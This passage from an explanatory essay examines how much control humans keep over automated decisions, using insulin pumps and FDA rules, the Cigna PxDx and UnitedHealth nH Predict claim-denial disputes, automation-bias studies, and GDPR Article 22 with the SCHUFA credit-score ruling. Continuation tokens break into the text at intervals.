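A doctor can review one of Utah's prescription renewals as a single decision, but an automated insulin pump commonly adjusts the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Most of these adjustments are too small to be worth reviewing individually. If each check took a minute, checking one day's adjustments would take 4 hours and 48 minutes, and someone would have to stay awake to check the overnight ones as they happened.

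People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up sugar (glucose) from the blood. They have to supply it themselves, in amounts that vary with food, exercise, illness and the time of day. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A severe shortage can turn the blood acidic within hours, an emergency called diabetic ketoacidosis. Too much insulin makes glucose drop too low (hypoglycaemia), and the person may become confused or lose consciousness.

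An automated system has a glucose sensor worn on the body, an algorithm that calculates doses, and a pump that delivers insulin under the skin.

1. The sensor sends a new glucose reading.
2. The algorithm uses recent readings and the insulin already given to forecast the patient's glucose. The forecast in Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* looks 30 minutes ahead.
3. The algorithm compares the forecast with a target and calculates the next dose.
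4. The pump delivers the dose, whose effect shows up in later readings.

Insulin pumps deliver a trickle of *basal* insulin overnight and between meals, and larger single doses, called *boluses*, for meals or to bring down high glucose. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, Medtronic's 670G pump adjusts basal insulin every five minutes. It can stop delivery up to 30 minutes before glucose would reach a preset low, and it restarts it when glucose recovers. Some newer systems also give boluses automatically to bring down high glucose.

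Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because the measurement feeds back into the dose. The term describes only the machine's feedback, so a "closed-loop" pump may still depend on a person.

Manufacturers call most of these pumps hybrid because they still need input from the user. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that the user of a hybrid system has to program the insulin for meals, while the user of a fully closed loop does not. Food can raise glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it, so a system that waits for the sensor to detect the rise starts late. An FDA (2025) clearance record uses "hybrid" in a second sense, applying it to the Omnipod 5 pump because the pump can run with its algorithm on or off.

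### What the patient and the clinic still do

Before eating, the user of a typical hybrid pump estimates the carbohydrates in the meal and enters the number. The iLet, a pump whose makers call it a "bionic pancreas", requires less input. Its user picks one of three meal sizes and the algorithm does the calculations, according to *Closed-loop therapy*.

The patient can also change the target. On the Omnipod 5, she can switch on a temporary Activity feature before exercise, which makes insulin work more strongly. The pump then gives less insulin and aims for 150 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), according to an FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces. She can pause insulin delivery or return to manual control, and she has to replace worn-out parts and respond to alarms.

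A clinician prescribes the system, helps choose its settings and reads its records at later visits. If the visits are three months apart, the pump makes about 26,000 adjustments between them. The clinician looks for patterns, such as a drop in glucose at four every morning, and changes a setting if she finds one.

The clinician sets the twiist pump's maximum basal rate once, and the pump applies it for months. This setting can matter more than anything the patient does on a given day. The pump relies on programmed basal rates, and clinicians report that raising the maximum lets the algorithm bring down high glucose quickly, even in people who rarely give themselves a bolus (Bellini, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*).

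### One night in numbers

Suppose a woman goes to sleep wearing a hybrid pump that normally gives her 1.2 units of basal insulin an hour, or 0.1 units per cycle. The pump halves the dose if it forecasts that her glucose will be 100 mg/dL or less in half an hour, and stops the insulin if it forecasts 70 or less. It sounds an alarm when her measured glucose reaches 70. These thresholds are invented for the example, and real systems have their own. From 1:55, her glucose falls by 1 mg/dL a minute.

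| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Forecast for 30 minutes later | Pump's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:55 | 135 | 105 | Gives the usual 0.1 units |
| 2:00 | 130 | 100 | Gives 0.05 units per cycle |
| 2:30 | 100 | 70 | Stops the insulin |
| 3:00 | 70 | 40 | Keeps it stopped and sounds the alarm |

By the time the alarm sounds, the pump has reduced or withheld twelve doses in a row, cutting her insulin by 0.9 units in total. If one unit lowers her glucose by 30 mg/dL, her glucose will eventually be about 27 mg/dL higher than it would have been with the full doses. That may be enough if her basal rate was only slightly too high, and on many such nights her glucose would level off before reaching 70 and she would sleep until morning.

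The table shows a worse night. She overestimated the carbohydrates in a late supper and took two more units of insulin than she needed, enough to lower her glucose by 60 mg/dL. The pump can withhold insulin, but it cannot remove what is already under her skin or supply the sugar she needs.

Take 54 mg/dL as the point at which harm begins. At the same rate of fall, she reaches it at 3:16, sixteen minutes after the alarm. Suppose she takes two minutes to wake, one to read the screen and two to drink the juice beside her bed, and the sugar needs another ten minutes to work:

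2 + 1 + 2 + 10 = 15 minutes < 16 minutes.

She has one minute to spare, so she would be too late if she slept through the first five minutes of the alarm. Sensor readings lag behind changes in the body, and that delay may also use up the spare minute.

The first sign of trouble was the forecast at 2:00, so she had 76 minutes to intervene, but she slept through the first 60. An alarm at 2:30 would have left her 46 minutes. It would also have woken her every night the pump could have prevented the low by itself, and a person who is woken often enough may turn the system off.

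### Regulation without an approval gate

Nobody could approve each of these doses, so the FDA regulates the system that produces them. In December 2019 it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, an algorithm that calculates insulin doses and commands a separate pump to deliver them. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote the decision into federal regulations. A new type of device automatically falls into class III, which requires premarket approval. The FDA moved these controllers down to class II, provided that manufacturers meet "special controls".

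The manufacturer must show how the controller performs in its intended users and run a study showing that they can operate it safely. The controller may work only with sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this kind of use or otherwise accepts. There must be a training plan for patients and clinicians. The system must keep treatment safe if its parts lose their connection.

The controller must also record every command and confirmation, every malfunction, and every alarm and its acknowledgement. An investigator can use this record to find out whether a pump gave a wrong dose and whether anyone answered the alarm. The special controls do not require a person to approve any dose.

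These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. According to MobiHealthNews, the FDA warned at the time of the authorisation that "incorrect and inappropriate calculation" and delays in delivering insulin could still occur. The agency also listed lost connections and cyberattacks among the risks.

A simpler kind of controller can only stop and restart insulin, and the FDA's *Product Classification* database lists it as a separate product. The software in one Medtronic version has no user interface, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). Its alarms appear on the pump or in a phone app. A patient's ability to override a dose can therefore depend on a different product from the one that calculated the dose, which is one reason the special controls cover communication between devices in detail.

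The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers a wider group of machines, including ventilators that adjust oxygen and systems that adjust anaesthesia. It is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach if it complies with the law. Much of it concerns what a machine should do when no clinician is choosing the dose.

One recommendation is to constrain the dose. A manufacturer might limit the amount per cycle, how fast it can change, and the total over time, including what the machine has delivered "but the body has not yet responded to". The last limit is especially important for insulin. Without it, an algorithm could respond to high glucose after supper by adding insulin every five minutes before the first dose had taken effect, causing severely low glucose two hours later.

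When a device detects a fault and stops its normal operation, it enters a *fallback mode*. If this mode relies on a person, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers consider how quickly that person can react and whether she has the access and training to take over. A mode that waits for a sleeping patient to take control would meet these criteria poorly.

If the Omnipod 5 receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it switches, without waking anyone, to a limited automatic mode that gives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives. The cap prevents a large overdose, but the pump still has no current glucose reading. If the woman's sensor had failed at 2:30, even her ordinary basal rate would have been too much.

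The guidance also recommends a warning when a device nears its limits, for example if it has been delivering at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. A device that succeeds in holding a measurement steady can also hide that the patient is getting worse, because the alarm for that measurement never sounds. For instance, an infection can increase a patient's need for insulin, and the pump may keep her glucose normal by giving more and more. The rising dose then shows the problem before the glucose reading does.

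The FDA names automation bias, complacency, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation as hazards to plan for. Bainbridge's irony, that automation can weaken the skills people need when it fails, applies to patients as well as control-room operators. A patient whose pump has calculated her doses for five years may have to calculate one herself if it breaks.

### What the trials found

The six-month trial of Control-IQ included 168 people aged 14 or older with type 1 diabetes. Everyone had a pump and a glucose sensor, but only one randomly assigned group used the algorithm. The comparison therefore measures what automatic adjustment adds to equipment patients could already get.

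Researchers usually report *time in range*, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the algorithm, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. The algorithm group also spent less time with low glucose, and all participants completed the trial.

UVA Health's *FDA Approves UVA-Developed Artificial Pancreas* reports that neither group had severe hypoglycaemia. One person in the algorithm group developed ketoacidosis because of a fault in the equipment that carries insulin from the pump. An algorithm can order a larger dose as glucose rises, but this doesn't help if the insulin doesn't reach the body. The University of Virginia developed the algorithm and one of its doctors led the trial, so the trial was not independent of the developers.

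The bionic pancreas trial, presented in 2022, compared 13 weeks on the iLet, a pump that needs less input from its users, with 13 weeks of the participants' usual insulin treatment. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* combines four randomised 13-week studies, with between 90 and 324 participants. It reports that the iLet lowered HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over the previous two or three months, by about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Time in the target glucose range rose, with minimal increases in hypoglycaemia or other harms.

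Ninety people from the comparison group then switched to the iLet for another 13 weeks. Their HbA1c also improved, without more hypoglycaemia, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because nobody stayed on the old treatment for comparison. The smallest of the four combined studies also has 90 participants, so some of the studies may describe the same people. The manufacturer, Beta Bionics, supplied the pumps and part of the funding, and a US government institute also funded the trial.

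Results from daily life are similar. *Closed-loop therapy* reports that more than 100,000 users of Medtronic's later 780G pump spent an average of 72% of the time in range and 2% below it. These records have no comparison group, but they suggest that automatic dosing works outside trials, at least for people who keep using it.

### People who turned the automation off

The FDA approved the 670G in September 2016. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first commercial closed-loop device. Many early users didn't keep using it. According to *Closed-loop systems*, 33% of adults in one set of records had stopped after 12 months, and 30% of children in another had stopped after six.

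Their main reasons were sensor errors, too many alarms, and the finger pricks needed to check and calibrate the sensor. The 670G needed calibration every 12 hours, and also whenever the pump prompted for it. People who kept using it also complained of broken sleep and frequent exits from automatic mode. A forced exit may be the right response to an unreliable sensor, but it returns dosing to the patient at a time she hasn't chosen.

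Others kept using the automation, but less often. In *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, children spent an average of 78% of the time in automatic mode after four weeks and 63% after six months. In *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, 31% of a diverse group of adults never turned the closed loop on.

The same article cites early findings that people with higher HbA1c, who had the most to gain from the algorithm, used it less, possibly because keeping it running felt like more work. A safety feature that requires frequent attention can therefore lead the people it would help most to stop using it and go back to making every dosing decision themselves.

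The 2019 trial, in which nobody dropped out, is consistent with these findings because it used a different system and volunteers who had agreed to take part for six months. According to *Closed-loop systems*, the 780G fixed many of the 670G's problems and is much easier to use.

### Pumps that need no meal announcement

Manufacturers now want to remove the meal announcement as well. A plan published by Marks and colleagues in October 2026, and sponsored by the charity Breakthrough T1D, defined a fully closed loop for type 1 diabetes. According to a summary by Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, the system must work without mandatory announcements of meals or exercise, and glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time.

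The plan then ranks systems by time in *tight* range, between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Class 3 requires more than 50%, class 2 more than 70%, and class 1 more than 90%. Trials must also show that people with high diabetes distress or poor quality of life feel better, and that those already doing well don't get worse. Participants must represent patients in general, so a company cannot qualify by testing only highly engaged people on low-carbohydrate diets.

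A system can achieve good glucose results without being fully closed. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pumps, reports that its planned Omnipod 6 kept people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes in tight range 54% of the time, compared with 47% on the Omnipod 5. The 54% is above the class 3 threshold, but users still gave themselves boluses in that part of the trial. The new algorithm also had a lower glucose target (100 mg/dL instead of 110), which may explain some of the improvement.

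A small trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm shows more directly what the announcement contributes. Twenty-four adults with type 1 diabetes spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing when they liked. Bellini gives their average time in range:

| Meal announcements | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Every meal | 82.3% |
| None | 73.8% |
| When the user chose | 76.7% |

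Without meal announcements, participants' time in range fell by 8.5 percentage points, or about two hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% throughout. Some patients would gladly give up two hours in range to stop counting carbohydrates at every meal. But these participants already had well-controlled diabetes, with about 83% of their time in range on the 780G, and nobody has yet tested the algorithm in people with higher HbA1c. The trial also didn't measure the burden of each approach, although reducing that burden is the main reason for dropping the announcements.

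Fully closed systems have made more progress in type 2 diabetes, where the body usually still makes some insulin. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports a randomised trial in adults on dialysis, each of whom tried both treatments. The 26 people in the main analysis spent 52.8% of the time in a target glucose range of roughly 100 to 180 mg/dL with the automated system, and 37.7% with standard treatment. They also spent slightly less time with low glucose when using the automated system.

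Insulet began a larger trial in 2026 that will enrol up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes. Its system needs neither initial settings nor meal announcements. The company plans to apply to the FDA in 2027 and start selling the system in 2028. In November 2026, MiniMed (2026) still described its fully closed technology as investigational, and Tandem's newly cleared pump was a hybrid.

### Four labels on one pump

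The four questions from the loan examples have different answers for different parts of the same pump, as the table shows for the woman with the hybrid system.

| Decision process | If she does nothing | Time to intervene | Information and authority | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One five-minute adjustment | The pump gives the dose | None while she sleeps | She can suspend insulin, but nobody tells her about the dose first | Out of the loop |
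| A night of adjustments | The pump goes on dosing | 16 minutes from the alarm | She can see her glucose, suspend insulin and eat sugar | On the loop, if the alarm wakes her |
| A meal bolus | The pump gives no meal bolus | No deadline, though a late dose works less well | She knows what she is about to eat and enters it | In the loop |
| The settings | The old settings stay in force | Days or months | She and her clinician can read the records and change the settings | Advance limits on later doses |

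A person is also in the loop for a settings change if someone must enter the new value, as with Bank C's refusal score. The last row has a different label because it describes how the settings affect the thousands of doses that follow.

The patient's degree of control over mealtime insulin depends on which doses are counted. A hybrid pump gives no meal bolus until she enters the food, so she is a gate for that dose. She is not a gate for all the insulin given because of the meal, since the pump also responds to rising glucose when she forgets to enter it. MiniMed sells a feature that detects meals and can add insulin if the user has missed or underestimated a dose. A fully closed loop handles the meal through another series of small adjustments, and she is out of the loop for each of them.

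The device can also take over setting limits that people would otherwise set in advance. The 780G's algorithm already adapts to its user, and Insulet's fully closed system is meant to start without any user settings. Clinicians who no longer set the basal rate cannot correct it at the next visit, so their control would depend on which limits the manufacturer still lets them change.

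## Insurance denials that a doctor signs in seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it on medical grounds, which makes the doctor an approval gate, like the loan officer at Bank A. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

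### How PxDx worked

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", handles bills for care the patient has already received, mostly tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars. Each claim carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.

1. Cigna keeps a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which it accepts each one.
2. Software compares the codes on the claim with the list.
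3. If they match, the software approves payment.
4. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically.

Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

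Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary." The denial letter had a medical director's signature, and the same director refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

Cigna built PxDx because a conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. For small bills, it was cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 Cigna was paying for every test for nerve damage without review, and it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. A conventional review would have cost more than that, so the refusals would save money only with almost no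 human review.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna was entitled to refuse, and called manual review of each one an "administrative hassle". He has a point about the easy cases, because a doctor who opens the file will usually agree with the list if it is medically sound. But the reason to have a doctor review claims is to catch the exceptions, and a code cannot show why a particular patient's doctor ordered an unusual test.

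Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews never deny care because they take place after the patient has received it. Asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company called this description "incorrect" but declined to explain further. Its account fits step 3, but it has not said what its doctors examined in 1.2 seconds. Nobody has published the number of claims the system approved, so the denial rate cannot be calculated from the 300,000 denials.

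If no denial went out until a medical director signed, she was in the loop. She may even have had the authority to remove a claim from the batch, but without the file she couldn't know which one to remove. Her approval was therefore nominal, satisfying a legal requirement for a doctor's decision without adding a doctor's judgement.

### Five minutes for each denial

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. Five minutes each would take much longer:

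300,000 × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours.

A doctor working 40 hours a week puts in 320 hours over eight weeks, so Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors doing nothing but reviewing claims. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have been full-time work for 32 doctors.

At an assumed $150 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time would cost $12.50, far less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test it refused. Most of the cost of a conventional denial must therefore come from other work, probably obtaining the records and having a nurse prepare them. If Cigna had been required to properly review each claim, it might have paid most of them, as it had done before PxDx, instead of hiring 78 doctors.

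Without a working gate, patients depend on appeals, an after-the-fact review that happens only if they request it. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 of 300,000 denials. Van Terheyden did appeal, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the blood test, and Cigna paid.

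Members sued Cigna in California in 2023, accusing it of breaking a state rule that requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. The case is ongoing. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

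In a second dispute, the doctors' employer says they do read the file. UnitedHealth is the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, such as weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in its database and estimates, among other things, how long she will stay in care.

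The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The two sides disagree about how much discretion UnitedHealth Group's staff have. The company's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a two-level process. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these doctors issue denials, after an individual review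 and without relying on nH Predict. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in which each side summarised its case, the plaintiffs alleged that the company forces its nurses and doctors to follow the software's prediction precisely.

The strongest support for the plaintiffs comes from an investigation by the news site STAT. According to the summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, internal documents showed that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, which is less than five hours for a 20-day projection. A coordinator with such a target could read the whole file and still not be free to act on it. The plaintiffs say that naviHealth's staff lacked authority, which is a different problem from the Cigna doctors' lack of information.

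Even by UnitedHealth's own account, the software may influence the outcome. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, but says they choose the dates by their own clinical judgement. Suppose a patient needs 24 days to recover and the software predicts 17. A coordinator may review her on day 16, when she can walk but not yet climb stairs, and refer her to a doctor who could reasonably decide either way. If the software had predicted 25, nobody would have questioned her stay until she was ready to leave. A doctor makes the decision in both cases, but the software affects when the doctor is asked to make it.

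In February 2025 the trial judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, but it does not have to hand over the source code.

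No court has yet ruled on whether the software made the decisions. UnitedHealth Group denied the central allegations and opposed a class action in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) postponed an earlier deadline in September and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

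### What reversed denials can prove

News stories often say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint and refers to the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, and those with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other denials could be much lower.

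Better figures exist for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility in the first place. They come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). According to PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care professionals, the 19 companies in the report refused 12% of admission requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the companies overturned 95% of those.

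For every 1,000 requests, the insurers refused 120. About 22 of those refusals led to an appeal, and about 21 of the appeals ended in the patient's favour. The other 98 refusals were never reviewed again. If only a quarter of them were wrong, more wrong refusals stood than were overturned on appeal.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It refused 14%, against 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors, as the hospital association AHA reports, and insurers overturned 97% of its refusals on appeal. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) connects the higher rate with the algorithm. That inference is shaky. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period the inspector general studied. If so, something else explains the difference,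 such as naviHealth's criteria, its incentives or the patients it handles.

A Senate investigation that the Minnesota court cites has the same problem. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019, when the company began using both the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software. Because UnitedHealth started using them together, the increase doesn't show which of them caused it.

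### Rules that describe the reviewer's task

American lawmakers and regulators have responded by specifying who must review a denial and what that person must do. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, has also begun a pilot called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain services. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the pilot has run in six states since January 2026 and will last six years. The pilot covers items that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

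| Rule | Who must decide on a denial | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (in force since January 2025) | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force since July 2026) | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
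| Medicare Advantage rules (since 2024) | A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise | Apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient's history, notes and doctors' recommendations |
| WISeR pilot (since January 2026) | A licensed clinician | Follow "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures" |

Arizona's law fits the PxDx problem best, because a doctor who signs fifty denials at once has not reviewed any of them individually. California's law is better suited to nH Predict, which makes its estimate by comparing a patient with past cases. The law forbids insurers to let software base a decision solely on data about a group of patients. In 2024, CMS similarly told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. UnitedHealth says it already works this way.

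All four regimes concentrate on denials and leave room for automatic approvals. California's law is the least clear on this. It reserves determinations of medical necessity to clinicians in general terms, but its express ban on AI covers only denying, delaying or changing care. Stricter control of denials makes sense for payment, because a mistaken denial leaves a patient with a bill or without treatment, while a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money. In Utah's pilot, mistaken approvals are the greater risk, because an approval there sends a drug to the patient.

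None of the four sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per doctor. A medical director could open each file for ten seconds and claim to have complied. The older rules were not obviously weaker. Maryland already required an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible with each case, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply. But regulators did not know what the doctors were doing. Cigna did, because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. A regulator who could demand such records could work out the average time per denial by dividing a doctor's hours by the number of denials.

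Under WISeR, CMS pays the technology companies a share of the spending they prevent, so a clinician who approves a claim reduces her employer's income. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the pilot has led to excessive denials. In March 2026 it sued CMS for records that might show how well the safeguards work.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

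These laws rely on a qualified person who looks at the case to notice when the software is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on a similar task in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and placed each one in a standard category of cancer risk, after seeing a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining forty were wrong.

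| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine misled them, the very experienced group reached the right answer in only five or six of the twelve cases, and the inexperienced group in two or three. The exact percentages may not carry over to a clinic, because five people make a small group and 30% is a high error rate for a medical product. Still, these readers could see the whole image and knew that researchers were watching. A doctor with a batch of fifty denials and no records is much less able to resist automation bias.

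Training people to use AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed the cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group with unaltered advice.

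*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people. Where the people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

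In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the software 73%, and the two together 69%, so adding people made the answers less accurate than the software's alone. In another, people classified photographs of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. A person who knows the subject better than the software can usually tell which of its suggestions to reject.

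A doctor with the patient's file should be able to consider facts that the software cannot, since it checks only the two codes on the claim against a list. Without the file, she knows nothing that the software doesn't. When patients and their doctors supplied arguments and records on appeal, the same insurers that had refused admission to a nursing facility reversed their decisions 95% of the time. So human review can correct these decisions, at least in cases strong enough for someone to contest.

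Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop mainly to make a system look safe. They draw on Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by giving institutions cover to adopt flawed algorithms. PxDx fits his argument well. A signature was enough to satisfy the rule, so Cigna could deny claims without investigating them. A rule that banned medical denials without a full review would have forced it to pay or investigate.

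Software can also direct a reviewer's attention without proposing the answer. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than the usual two readers for every image. The trial did not test the software without radiologists, so we don't know how many of its errors they caught. But the software saved time on easy images that radiologists could spend on difficult ones. An insurer could use the same method to send routine mismatches to one doctor and unusual cases to two.

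## Credit scores and the lender who relies on them

At the insurers, the software and the reviewing doctor belonged to the same business, but in consumer lending one company often calculates an applicant's credit score and another decides whether to lend to her. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. When a bank refuses someone a loan because of her SCHUFA score, each company can point to the other's part in the decision.

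### Article 22 and "solely automated" decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Article 22 of the regulation applies under three conditions:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, behaviour or finances).
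3. The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is what Bank C sends its customers.

A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if she explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let her ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. So Bank C could perhaps keep its two-second refusals, as long as applicants can get a human review afterwards.

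Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. A bank may not be able to avoid the article by having someone approve every refusal, even though it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concluded from a review of case law that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement (FPF, 2022). A nominal approval like the Cigna doctors' signatures might therefore leave a decision within Article 22.

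### The SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018 a woman called OQ in the court papers applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank described as a "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA's database contained no missed payments in her name.

SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely a person is to do something in the future, such as repay a loan. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) explains that the company assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what it knew about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

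The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In 2021 its judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

SCHUFA's position seemed reasonable. It lends no money, and a bank can ignore the score it has paid for. If the decision process starts with the loan application and ends with the bank's answer, calculating the score is a preparatory step, much like fetching the payment history at Bank A.

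The CJEU disagreed in December 2023, in what Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The judges considered the word "decision" broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the applicant a consumer loan in almost all cases.

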